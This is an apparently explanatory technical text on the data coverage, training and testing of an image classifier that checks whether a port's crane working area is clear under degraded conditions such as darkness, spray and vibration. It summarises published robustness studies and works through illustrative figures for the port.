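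To test whether the checklist's entries make images harder to process, Zendel and colleagues marked the hazardous areas in images from three datasets and ran six stereo algorithms on them. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the error rate was higher in the marked areas than in the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Randomly placed areas of similar size had about the same error rate as the whole image. The results for the third dataset are less reliable, because it had correct depth values for fewer than half of its pixels. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) reports a follow-up with five datasets and nine algorithms, in which frames with hazards again tended to be the difficult ones. Both studies support using guide words to find difficult images, but they concern depth estimation, so they do not show which hazards would mislead a classifier on a quay.

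Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the equipment instead. Analysts take each component, ask how it can fail and trace the effect on the output. Ceccarelli and Secci applied this method to the lens, body, colour filter, sensor and image processor of a vehicle camera, and added failures from the literature. Their summary lists 26 failures, each with the component, its input and output, and the effect, which is either an altered image or no image. A simple check can detect a missing image, but the classifier will still assign a label to an altered one.

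The list also contains failures that a search based on weather would miss. Lasers from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, can damage a camera's image sensor and leave bright lines in the picture. Ceccarelli and Secci call this very rare with current technology, but a port with laser-guided vehicles could easily add it to its list. The mounting is not one of their five components, so they have no separate entry for a camera that has turned on its bracket. An analyst using the guide word "other than" would find that hazard immediately, which is a good reason to use both methods.

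### From hazards to measurable factors

Some entries in the hazard list will look alike in an image but have different causes. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) assigns each degradation one main cause and one main visible effect. The four causes are the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, and data transfer or other system faults. The 11 effects include noise, blur, occlusion and changes in illumination. The combinations of cause and effect form 12 groups.

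Blur is their main example. A lens out of focus, movement during the exposure and smoothing by the image processor can all blur a picture. These kinds of blur differ in where they appear and how they grow, and a model that copes with one may fail on another. If the port tagged all such images "blurred", a large number of out-of-focus images could hide the fact that it had none blurred by vibration.

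The port would need finer causes than the taxonomy offers, because a loose lens and a shaking camera could both fall under "sensor and optics". It should also allow several tags per image, because an image taken at dusk with a long exposure can be degraded by both. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that assigning one main cause simplifies such mixed cases. They demonstrated the taxonomy on object detection with one degradation at a time, and did not test whether it helps a team find gaps in a dataset. Their results do suggest that the list should include equipment faults, since simulated camera and system failures produced abrupt patterns that conventional test sets represent poorly.

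Each hazard then needs a factor with a small number of values. The port might begin with these five, again with invented limits:

| Factor | Values | How staff determine the value |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day (over 1,000 lux), dusk (50 to 1,000), night (5 to 50) | Light meter beside the working area |
| Vibration | None (swing under 0.005°), weak (up to 0.03°), strong (up to 0.06°) | Gyroscope on the camera |
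| Condensation | No, yes | Inspection of the image, with a humidity sensor in the housing |
| Spray | No, yes | Inspection of the image for drops and salt |
| Aim | Correct (within 0.1°), shifted (0.1° to 0.5°) | Comparison of landmarks with a stored picture |

A single value can span a wide range of conditions, so a dataset could count as covering "dusk" without any image from its darker half. The brightest dusk image here has 20 times as much light as the darkest. With a fixed exposure that collects 10,000 electrons per pixel at the bright end, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from about 100 to about 22 at the dark end. The port could split dusk into two values, but each extra value adds combinations to collect.

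Staff should record the tags when they take the images, because they cannot recover a gyroscope reading from a picture later. An image with a missing reading should be tagged "unknown". If the software fills in "none" instead, images from a shaking camera may count as evidence about a steady one. Two people should tag a sample independently to check that they agree on what counts as spray. When the camera's aim has shifted, the people who label images "clear" or "occupied" must go by the painted lines on the quay, not by the position in the picture.

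### Counting combinations

The simplest check is whether every value occurs at least once in the data. The five factors have 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 values. A stricter check is whether every combination of values, one from each factor, occurs. There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 such combinations. With 20 factors of three values each, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations, far more than anyone could photograph.

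Combinatorial coverage offers counts in between. A t-way combination fixes the values of t factors, so "night with strong vibration" is a two-way combination, or pair. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a dataset D as

CC_t(D) = (number of different t-way combinations in D) / (number of valid t-way combinations)

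"Valid" excludes combinations that cannot occur. The example has 57 pairs, all of which are valid:

- Light and vibration form 3 × 3 = 9 pairs.
- Light forms 3 × 2 = 6 pairs with each of the three two-valued factors, or 18 in total.
- Vibration likewise forms 18 pairs with them.
- The three two-valued factors form 4 pairs for each choice of two, or 12 in total.

Now suppose the port starts from a dry, steady day with a clean window and the correct aim, and changes one factor at a time. The starting point and seven changes make eight settings. The images contain all 12 values, but no image has more than one factor that differs from the starting point. For two factors with a and b values, the dataset therefore contains a + b − 1 of the a × b pairs of values. That makes 5 pairs for light and vibration, 24 for the six combinations of a three-valued and a two-valued factor, and 9 for the rest,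 for a total of 38 of 57, or 67%.

One of the 19 missing pairs is night with strong vibration, which is among the most important gaps. Reporting only that every value is present would hide it.

With one more setting and a better choice of values, the port can cover all 57 pairs:

| Light | Vibration | Condensation | Spray | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | None | No | No | Correct |
| Day | Weak | No | No | Shifted |
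| Day | Strong | Yes | Yes | Shifted |
| Dusk | None | Yes | No | Correct |
| Dusk | Weak | No | Yes | Correct |
| Dusk | Strong | No | No | Shifted |
| Night | None | No | Yes | Shifted |
| Night | Weak | Yes | No | Correct |
| Night | Strong | No | No | Correct |

At least nine settings are needed, because light and vibration alone form nine pairs. But these nine settings contain only 83 of the 134 three-way combinations. For example, night with strong vibration and condensation is missing.

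The argument for stopping at pairs comes from studies of conventional software, which found that interactions among a few factors cause nearly all failures. Cody and colleagues caution that a machine learning system may not fail in the same way each time, so one test per combination may be too few. A classifier may also fail only when three conditions together remove too much of the picture. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a method that could reduce the testing needed by predicting the results of three-way and four-way tests from two-way results. Its aggregate error was below 7% on five vision and language benchmarks, but the error for a single combination can be much larger, so the port should still photograph the triples it considers most dangerous.

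The result also depends on how the port defines its factors. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, makes this point about splitting a factor in two. If the port treated light and vibration as one factor with nine values, there would be 66 pairs, and covering them would take at least 18 settings. Night with strong vibration, for example, would have to occur both with and without condensation. A claim to cover 100% of pairs would therefore be stronger, even for the same quay and camera.

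The labels need a similar check. The pair of night and strong vibration would count as covered even if the port photographed it only when the working area was empty. The port should therefore photograph each of the nine settings with and without a person in the area. It should also record how many images it has for each combination, because a combination counts as covered whether it has one image or a thousand.

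### Coverage in published image datasets

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, tried the method at the engineering company Bosch. They described a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car, using ten factors such as time of day, fog and the state of the road. The factors had 11,520 full combinations, and ruling out wet or icy roads without reflections left 9,216. A software tool covered all 321 valid pairs of factor values with 21 test cases.

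The team's eight existing scenarios covered only 175 of the pairs, or about 55%. Starting from these, the tool generated 15 more to cover the missing pairs. Gladisch and colleagues also drew test cases at random to imitate collection without a plan. Sets of 21 random cases missed about 28 pairs on average, sets of 50 missed about 3, and even sets of 100 sometimes missed one or two. The draws treated all values as roughly equally common. On a real quay, dry days are far more common than wet nights, so unplanned collection would probably miss more pairs than this experiment suggests.

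They then analysed two public driving datasets. These lacked detailed tags for conditions, so the team instead recorded whether each type of object, such as cars, bridges and tunnels, was visible in each image. The training images of the first dataset, Cityscapes, covered 89.8% of pairs and its validation images 82.9%. The second, larger dataset covered 96.4%. The team found, without running a model, that the Cityscapes validation images contained no tunnels. But the percentages measure only the coverage of objects, not whether either dataset contains enough darkness or spray.

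A team can also compare two datasets directly. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), who include Richard Kuhn of the US standards institute NIST, proposed a measure for this purpose. Cody and colleagues define it as the share of t-way combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. With T as the images from use and S as the training images, the formula is

SDCC_t(T, S) = (number of t-way combinations in T but not in S) / (number in T)

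A value of 0 means the training images contain every combination that occurs in use, and 1 means they contain none. Kuhn explains in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that the measure can indicate when a model may not transfer well to a new setting and which images to add before retraining it.

On the quay, the list of missing combinations is more useful than the measure. Suppose T consists of images from clear nights with strong vibration, and S is the dataset that varied one factor at a time. Each image in T has ten pairs of values, nine of which occur in S. The measure is therefore only 0.1, although S lacks the pair that makes these nights difficult.

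### Factors that nobody named

Coverage counts only the factors on the list. If welding flashes are not listed, the nine settings above cover 100% of pairs whether or not any image shows a flash. Once the port adds flashes as a factor with two values, no and yes, there are 24 new pairs and 81 in total. If none of the existing images contain flashes, they cover 69 of the 81 pairs, or 85%, which may still sound high for a dataset with no flashes.

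Gladisch and colleagues ran into this problem when they added road friction to a model of roads and lanes. Their earlier 420 test cases had covered every pair, but the team had implicitly assumed normal friction in all of them. They needed 63 new cases to cover the other three levels. When they instead assigned friction to the old cases at random, they needed no new cases nine times out of ten. Natural variation can therefore cover a factor before anyone names it. The port benefits from this only if it collects images over many days, and it can confirm the coverage only by going back and tagging those images.

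Leaving out a factor can also make coverage useless as a warning of lower accuracy. Cody and colleagues compared coverage with a classifier's accuracy on rotated handwritten digits. Accuracy was lower where coverage was poorer, but this relationship disappeared when they left out the one factor that was sensitive to rotation, because the remaining factors, such as the image's average brightness, hardly changed when a digit was rotated.

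Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns*, a report on military systems for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, that better lists reduce this problem but cannot remove it. An autonomous system needs data that are complete, accurate and consistent with the data from its development, and harsh and changing surroundings will sometimes prevent this. Holland Michel concludes that such systems are liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A team can be confident that something unlisted will eventually happen without knowing what it will be.

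The argument is strongest for the conflicts Holland Michel has in mind, where an opponent may deliberately create new conditions. A fixed camera above one berth is exposed to less varied conditions, and a short period of use could pass without any such failure. But the port would be unwise to assume that its list is complete for years of outdoor use. It needs a safe response to conditions outside the list and ways to discover them.

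*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) makes a similar distinction for safety-critical perception. Teams can test known critical cases on purpose, but they find unknown ones only "by chance". The paper therefore recommends field testing combined with other methods. A port can make chance discoveries more likely and ensure that someone records them.

Incident logs are an easy place to start. Repair records show how often brackets move and seals fail, and cleaning records show when salt builds up. But logs of the classifier's mistakes are one-sided. The crew notices a false "occupied" because it stops the crane, and may report it, but a false "clear" that injures nobody may leave no trace. The port should therefore have people check a random sample of images labelled "clear", as well as the images that caused complaints.

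Operators know about conditions that are not in any log. For example, a crane driver may know that low sun shines straight into the camera for two weeks in October, or that crews park a trailer under the camera when it rains. Asking operators about specific events, such as the last time they distrusted the camera, will probably reveal more than asking them to list all hazards.

In a trial deployment, the camera labels images while people keep full control of the crane. Staff can compare the labels with what happened and add a factor to the list when a mistake has a cause that is not already there. The trial should include the seasons and shifts in which the camera will work, since a summer trial would miss winter evenings. Even a full year may miss a condition that occurs once every five years, and estimating the chance of such an unseen condition requires a separate statistical argument.

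Zendel and colleagues also planned to update their checklist with lessons from systems in operation. Each time the port adds a factor to its list, staff have to go back and tag the old images for it. Where they can no longer tell whether the condition was present, they should tag the image "unknown", and the port should take new images.

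## How training data decide where a classifier is reliable

A coverage count shows the port which combinations of conditions its images lack, but not how the classifier will label images from those conditions. The classifier may still work on some of these combinations and do no better than chance on others, depending on how training uses the images.

### A rare condition in the average loss

Researchers call the penalty that the training program computes for each image the loss. Training lowers the average loss over the whole collection. If condition c supplies a share p_c of the images, and the average loss on those images is L_c, training minimises

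average loss = sum over all conditions of p_c × L_c

Suppose 10 of the port's 10,000 training images, a share of 0.001, come from wet nights (all figures for the port in this section are invented). If the loss on those images fell from 2.3 to 0.3, the average loss would fall by 0.002. It would fall by about as much if the loss on each of the other images fell by 0.002. A change that achieves the wet-night improvement but raises the loss on each of the other images by slightly more than 0.002 therefore raises the average, so training tends to reverse it.

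Rare images can still have a large influence late in training. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the score for the correct label, which is 0.001 for a score of 0.999 and 2.3 for a score of 0.1. Suppose the model's score for the correct label is only 0.1 on the ten images from wet nights but has reached 0.999 on the other 9,990. The losses add up to about 23 for the wet nights and 10 for the other images, so the ten images account for about 70% of the remaining loss. A large network can often learn to label them correctly.

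The model may fit the ten images by memorising them, for instance by linking the label "occupied" to the positions of the drops in one particular picture. Its loss on those images would then be close to zero, but it would be no better on the next wet night. To check for this, the port needs to test the model on images from other wet nights that were kept out of training.

A condition with no training images has no weight in training. The classifier applies features it learned from other conditions, and its performance depends on whether those features still work in the new one. A feature that responds to a person's outline may still work in a slightly noisy picture at dusk, but one that responds to the weave of a high-visibility jacket may fail with only a pixel or two of blur.

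### Training on one corruption and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) measured how well features learned from one kind of image work on other kinds. They trained copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to sort pictures into 16 categories such as dog, car and chair, for which random guessing would give an accuracy of 6.25%. One copy learned from ordinary colour pictures, and each of the others learned from pictures with a single alteration, such as blur, low contrast or noise.

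Each specialised network beat human observers on the corruption it had trained on. On other corruptions, it sometimes did slightly better than the network trained on ordinary pictures and sometimes worse. The clearest failure was between salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. A network trained on either one was close to chance on the other, although people find the two rather alike.

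Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks on everything except one of the two noises. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of picture in their training data. They scored about 11% to 14% on the missing noise, whereas a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

The experiment is a hard test of whether robustness carries over to new corruptions. The noise was strong, and the pictures with uniform noise were also grey and had only 30% of the original contrast. The networks started from random values and learned from about a fifth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Robustness may carry over more in networks with broader training. But the result shows that training on many corruptions does not necessarily protect a classifier against a new one, even one that looks familiar to a person.

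In a separate test of pretrained networks, Geirhos and colleagues found that one network classified almost every image with strong uniform noise as "bottle". A quayside classifier could also default to a single label, and its accuracy on dry days would not show whether that label was "occupied" or "clear".

### Resemblance between training and test images

Training on one corruption sometimes helps with another. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several networks with different kinds of augmentation, none of which included motion blur, and tested them all on motion-blurred pictures. Networks trained on overlaid, geometrically altered copies of each picture did much better than a network without this augmentation, but networks trained on colour changes did not. Several shifted copies laid over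 one another look much like a blurred picture.

To measure such resemblance, they used a network's internal features. For an alteration t, f(t) is the average change in the features when t alters a fixed set of pictures. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is

d = smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ over the sampled augmentations a

where c stands for random versions of the corruption. The distance is small if even one of the sampled augmentations resembles the corruption, however different the others are. Mintun and colleagues formed 512 augmentation methods from nine simple alterations and compared this distance with the error on 15 simulated corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that distance and error put the methods in exactly the same order. The measure worked poorly for changes in brightness, so a port could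 not rely on it to judge its images of dusk.

They also varied how much of the training data contained a particular noise. The error on that noise stayed low until almost none of the data contained it. This fits the calculation above, in which ten badly labelled images made up most of the remaining loss. But the experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. Even 1% of them is about 500 different pictures in each pass through the data, which offer much more variety than ten photographs from one wet night.

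If augmentation works because the augmented images resemble the corrupted ones, it should help less with corruptions that resemble nothing in the training data. Mintun and colleagues tested this by creating 30 new corruptions and choosing the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, a standard set of simulated corruptions. They adjusted the severity so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on one set as on the other.

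| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen alterations) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix (mixtures of altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix (also alters pictures inside another network) | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian cut the error on ImageNet-C by 8.8 percentage points, but by only 1.1 points on the new set of corruptions. Methods that alter training images in more varied ways, such as AugMix, kept more of their gains. Several robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on the new set, which makes it less likely that the new corruptions were simply harder.

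The port should therefore expect training on vibration blur to help somewhat with an out-of-focus lens, and hardly at all with glare from a salty window. Broad augmentation is still worthwhile, because Mintun and colleagues found that adding a few alterations similar to the corruption in the test images lowered the error much more than adding many dissimilar ones raised it.

### Models trained on pictures from the web

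A port today would probably start with a model already trained on a huge collection of web pictures, rather than with random values, and fine-tune it (train it further) on images from the quay. Many web pictures are noisy, blurred or foggy, so such a model may already have learned from corruptions that the port's own images lack.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C has become a poor test of unfamiliar conditions because similar corruptions already appear in web images. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression in LAION, a family of web image collections. They then designed six artificial corruptions that were unlikely to occur on the web and measured how far both test sets were from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of network features in two collections. Larger values mean less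 similarity. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new set.

Li and colleagues also point to models' lower accuracy on the new set. This is weaker evidence, because a corruption that destroys information can be difficult even if it is familiar. The distance measure is not conclusive either, because it compares whole collections and cannot rule out a few similar pictures in the training data.

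The team tested 58 vision models and 19 people on the six corruptions, each at five severities, again using 16 categories. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and gave 11,400 answers in total. To find out how much usable information the pictures still held, the team also fine-tuned one of the models on more than 336,000 photographs with the same six corruptions.

| Corruption | Best person | Best listed model | One model before fine-tuning | Same model after fine-tuning |
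|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched (shifted strips and colours) | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes over the picture | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers over the picture | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

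The fine-tuning figures for geometric shapes and stickers are less certain than the others because the paper's results for each severity level do not average to those figures.

Over all six corruptions, the best model scored 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had found people more robust than networks on almost every corruption. The comparison supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the best models have made real progress with unexpected images, rather than merely having seen the test corruptions during training.

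Fine-tuning raised the model's average accuracy from about 57% to about 88%, so the original model had missed a lot of information that was in the pictures. At the highest severity of vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Li and colleagues do not present fine-tuning as a way to make a model robust to new corruptions, since they tested the model on the same six corruptions it had just learned.

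Both readings can be correct, because a model can beat people on an unfamiliar corruption and still do far worse than it would after training on it. For the port, how much training could improve the model matters more than how the model compares with people, because an avoidable false "clear" is just as dangerous even if a person would have made the same mistake.

There is also reason to expect less from these models on the quay. Li and colleagues suspect that some of them identified hidden objects from the visible background. Water around a covered object, for example, suggests a boat or a fish. The background in the quayside camera's images is the same concrete whether or not anyone is in the working area, so it offers no such clue.

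The study also included two general-purpose models that take both text and images, GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%). Both date from 2024, and their makers have since released several newer generations, so these scores are not estimates for current models.

### Photographing the missing condition

Real photographs contain the effects of the actual lens, lamp, sea water and housing, including effects that nobody thought to simulate, but they are the slowest to obtain. Herbert (2023) notes in *Improving Robustness of Image Recognition Through Artificial Image Augmentation*, a University of Waikato thesis, that a team needs many images for each expected effect, and that the cost depends on how hard the effect is to reproduce.

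The port can wait for some conditions and stage others. It could switch off a floodlight, spray sea water on the window and attach a small motor to the bracket, while the crane is locked and a volunteer stands in the working area. Staging saves months of waiting, but water from a hose may form larger drops than wind-blown spray, so the port should compare staged images with a few from a real wet night.

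The number of separate occasions matters more than the number of frames. A camera that takes one picture per second collects 600 frames in ten minutes, but the drops on the window may barely move in that time. Ten frames from each of 20 nights give far more variety than 200 frames from one night. When the port divides its images into training and test sets, it should keep all the frames from one night in the same set. Otherwise, the test set will contain near-copies of the training images, and a model that has memorised them will appear to have learned the condition.

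The port also needs images with both labels in every condition. If crews avoid the working area on wet nights, nearly all the wet-night images will be labelled "clear". Training can then lower the loss by linking drops on the window to "clear", which would make the classifier more dangerous in the condition the port meant to cover.

### Giving rare images more weight

If the port has a few wet-night images and cannot wait for more, it can multiply their loss by a fixed factor. With a factor of 100, ten wet-night images count as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, and their share of the total weight rises from 0.1% to about 9% (1,000 / 10,990). Geirhos and colleagues used this method for rare categories, weighting each image in inverse proportion to the number of images in its category so that every category had the same influence.

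Reweighting takes a few lines of code and no new photographs, but it adds no information about wet nights. If the model has already memorised the ten images, a higher weight will change little. If one of the ten is mislabelled, that mistake will count 100 times. Reweighting also cannot help with a condition that has no images, because there is nothing to reweight.

The method is most useful when a rare condition is varied enough to learn from but makes up a small share of the collection, such as 300 images from 30 wet nights among 100,000 images. The port can check whether the factor is too high by comparing the loss on the training images with the loss on images from held-out wet nights. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the model is memorising the training images.

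### Rendering the condition

Software can add a corruption to existing photographs, which keep their labels as long as the evidence for those labels remains visible. Once the program is written, it can produce any number of versions with little further effort, but making them resemble what the camera would record is difficult.

A program that darkens a daytime picture by dividing every pixel value by 100 also divides the noise by 100, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at about 100. A real picture taken with a hundredth of the light has a ratio of about 9. To imitate it, the program has to convert the pixel values to electrons, reduce 10,000 electrons to 100, draw a random count around that average and add the read noise. A classifier trained on the simpler version would learn to handle dark pictures with almost no noise, which the camera never produces.

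In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) simulated 13 camera failures in 103 different settings on images of traffic signs. The failures included dirt, condensation, rain, blur and missing noise reduction. They trained three networks on each of three sign collections, once with only clean images and once with both clean and altered images, which gave 18 classifiers.

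Training on altered images improved accuracy on every failure. A separate test added one failure at a time to the training data of one network. Adding images with dirt raised its accuracy on the worst dirt setting from 0.74 to 0.96. The matching images helped most for every failure except condensation, for which images of a broken lens helped more. Very bright pictures, strong noise and ice remained difficult. Even with the full set of altered training images, the best accuracy on the Italian sign collection was 0.894 in the hardest ice setting.

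These results probably overstate what a port could expect, because the same 103 settings appear in training and testing. The dirt images, for example, use the same 36 overlays in both, so a network could learn those patterns without learning to cope with dirt in general. Atif and colleagues also altered each image in only one way at a time, which leaves out combinations such as dirt at night. A port that renders spray should use different drop patterns for training and testing, and should combine them with darkness and blur.

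An earlier study of traffic signs had less success with simulated corruption. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, trained seven fairly simple classifiers on 7,292 clean images of 14 types of sign from Belgian roads. They tested the classifiers on 12 kinds of altered image, such as rain, haze, blur and a dirty lens, at five severities. They then added 3,080 images to the training set in two different ways:

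- Altered copies of 20 images per sign type that were already in the training set changed average accuracy by −0.45%.
- Altered images from a driving simulator, with 220 different originals per sign type, raised accuracy in 72 of the 84 combinations of classifier and alteration.

The number of added images was the same, but the simulator images brought new angles, contrast and lighting. Temel and colleagues attribute the copies' poor result to the originals already being in the training set. This cannot be the full explanation, because Atif and colleagues also altered images already in their training set, and accuracy rose. However, they altered every training image and used larger networks pretrained on ImageNet. The safest choice for the port is to render effects on many different originals rather than produce hundreds of versions of a few good pictures.

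The simulator images also improved accuracy in haze by 2.22% on average, although none contained haze. Temel and colleagues attribute this to their simulated haze smoothing and brightening a picture much as blur and overexposure do. This agrees with what Mintun and colleagues later found on other pictures.

Herbert's thesis covers effects closer to those on the quay. It describes a program that renders nine outdoor effects: motion blur, brightness, darkness, sun flare, dirt, frost, raindrops in and out of focus, and the residue that water leaves behind. The program bends the scene behind each raindrop, as a real drop would. Herbert evaluated the effects on pictures of weeds, animals and trees, and concluded that rendered effects show potential as a substitute for natural ones but need further research. Because this does not establish that the two are equivalent, the port would still need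 real wet-night images to test a classifier trained on rendered ones.

### Learning how a condition changes an image

Some effects, such as the way a salt crust scatters light from three floodlights, are hard to program, but a second network can learn them from examples. It is trained on one set of pictures taken through a clean window and another taken through a salty one, and learns to turn the first kind into the second. The port can then apply it to thousands of labelled clean images.

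In the University of Pennsylvania thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) develops training methods based on such learned models of natural variation. Robey tests them on CURE-TSR, among other collections, and examines whether a model learned on one collection works on another. Such reuse would help a port with several berths, which could learn the effect of salt at one berth and apply it to clean images from the others.

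The examples of salty windows need no "clear" or "occupied" labels, but the port must still photograph the condition, and a network trained on one kind of crust may reproduce only that kind. The network can also change things other than salt. If most of the salty pictures show an empty quay, it may learn to remove people as part of the effect. The altered picture would then show an empty area still labelled "occupied". Staff should inspect a sample of the altered images, especially those with small or partly hidden people. This method also needs more computing and expertise than a program that draws drops.

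### When accuracy on clean images falls

Training on degraded images does not always reduce accuracy on clean ones. In the study by Atif and colleagues, it rose:

| Sign collection | Clean test images | Errors after training on clean images | Errors after training on clean and altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12,570 | 82 | 0 |
| Italian | 1,159 | 46 | 9 |
| Belgian | 2,505 | 7 | 3 |

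Part of the improvement may come from longer training. Both groups of networks went through their data ten times, but the second group had 104 times as many images, so their weights were adjusted far more times. Geirhos and colleagues raised the same concern about their own results, because their networks trained on two corruptions had gone through the data twice as often as those trained on one.

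In the fine-tuning experiment by Li and colleagues, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%, which means the error rate rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. If 95% of the port's images come from dry days, a fourfold rise in errors on those days could outweigh a large improvement on wet nights. Temel and colleagues measured changes only on degraded images, so their results do not show how the added data affected accuracy on clean ones.

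Accuracy on clean images is likely to fall when the added images teach the model to ignore something that matters in a clean image. Suppose the port renders small dark spots of dirt on thousands of images labelled "clear". The model learns to ignore dark spots a few pixels wide. But in a clean image, a spot that size may be the head of someone standing behind a container. The port can reduce this risk by adding the same spots to "occupied" images, by including many clean images with partly hidden people, and by using spots with the soft edges of real dirt on a window.

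Altering a training image can also change its correct label. When Temel and colleagues added mirrored and upside-down signs to the training data, average accuracy fell by 6.78%. Flipped copies of the "no parking" sign, which has a single diagonal line, contributed to a learned pattern with two crossed lines, as on a "no stopping" sign. Many training programs flip images by default, so developers should check this setting. On the quay, flipping would train the model on images with the working area on the other side of the picture, where a fixed camera will never show it.

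A small model has less capacity to learn several conditions at once, and weighting rare images very heavily worsens the trade-off between them. A change to the training data could lower the overall error but make the classifier miss more people on dry days, so the port should count false "clear" and false "occupied" labels on clean images before and after each change.

### When the image has lost the information

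No training data can help if the image no longer contains evidence of a person. *CURE-TSR* includes an example in which simulated video errors can move a sign partly or completely out of the small picture the classifier receives. These video errors were the only alteration for which the simulator images did not raise average accuracy, which changed by −0.12%.

Such images can even make a classifier more dangerous. Suppose condensation hides the whole working area, so that pictures with and without a person look the same and the model has to give them all the same score. The score for "occupied" that minimises the average loss is the share of these pictures in which someone is present. If that share is 2%, training moves the score towards 0.02. This is below the stopping threshold of 0.1 from the earlier example, so the crane would treat a completely fogged picture as "clear". More data of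 the same kind would make this result more consistent.

A balanced set of staged images would lead the classifier to give a score of 0.5, which would stop the crane, but only because staff chose that balance. It is safer to take unreadable images out of the "clear" group and give them a separate label, such as "cannot tell", that stops the crane.

An image can be readable even when no single pixel reveals the object in it. At dusk in mist, the jacket in the earlier example differed from the concrete by only 3 electrons per pixel, with noise of 11. But averaging n pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of √n. A person standing 40 metres away covers roughly 1,200 pixels, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio from about 0.3 to about 9. The image therefore still contains enough evidence to detect the person, and training images from misty evenings could teach a classifier to use it. A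 head above a container covers only about 50 pixels, for a ratio of about 2, and a classifier that searches the whole picture will find many random patches with ratios that high. Striped noise makes detection harder still, because it does not average out.

People's accuracy is an imperfect measure of how much useful information an image still contains. On the vertical-line images in LAION-C, the best person scored 55.3%, while the fine-tuned model reached 93.6%. A more direct check is to train a trial model on many images of the difficult condition and test it on held-out images from other days. If accuracy rises substantially, the original training set had a gap that more data can fill. If it stays near chance despite many varied examples, the port should spend on a heated window, better lamps or a second camera.

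## Testing with simulated degradation

Testing the classifier on real misty evenings could take the port years, and nobody can choose how thick the mist will be. A program can add mist, darkness or blur to existing images on demand, at any strength. Such a test measures how much of a condition the classifier tolerates, provided the simulation resembles what the camera would record.

### Running a severity sweep

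In a severity sweep, testers apply one corruption to the same images at increasing strengths and run the frozen classifier on every version. Suppose the port wants to know how dark the quay can get before the classifier misses too many people (all figures for the port in this section are invented). It takes 4,000 held-out images from days with about 1,000 lux on the ground, half of them with a person in the working area, and proceeds as follows:

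1. Express the strength as a quantity that staff can measure on the quay, here in lux. With the exposure fixed at 1/1000 of a second, 1,000 lux gives 10,000 electrons per pixel, so each lux gives 10.
2. Render each level with realistic noise, as described earlier, and then apply the camera's own noise reduction, sharpening and compression.
3. Run the classifier and count missed people and false alarms separately.
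4. Plot both results against the light level and mark where they fall below the requirement.
5. Add more levels around that point, and at least one beyond the limit of the operational design domain.

| Light | Electrons per pixel | SNR | People found | Empty images labelled "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lux (unaltered) | 10,000 | 100 | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| 200 lux | 2,000 | 44 | 99.7% | 98.4% |
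| 50 lux | 500 | 22 | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| 20 lux | 200 | 13 | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| 10 lux | 100 | 9 | 98.1% | 91.0% |
| 5 lux | 50 | 6 | 93.0% | 72.0% |

If the port requires the classifier to find at least 99% of people, linear interpolation between the measured points suggests that it meets the requirement down to about 18 lux. But at 20 lux, the classifier missed 16 of 2,000 people, and the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 0.5% to 1.3%, so the true rate could be above the permitted 1%. At 50 lux, it missed 10, and the interval is about 0.2% to 0.9%. The port can therefore claim that the classifier meets the requirement down to 50 lux in this simulation, but it needs more images to determine whether the classifier also does so at 20 lux.

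The port's operational design domain extends down to 5 lux, so the sweep has revealed a gap. The port can close it by adding lamps, training on more images from dark evenings, or raising the domain's lower limit.

The last column matters because a classifier that labels every very dark image "occupied" finds every person in those images. The curve for people found could then rise again at the dark end, even though the classifier is useless there.

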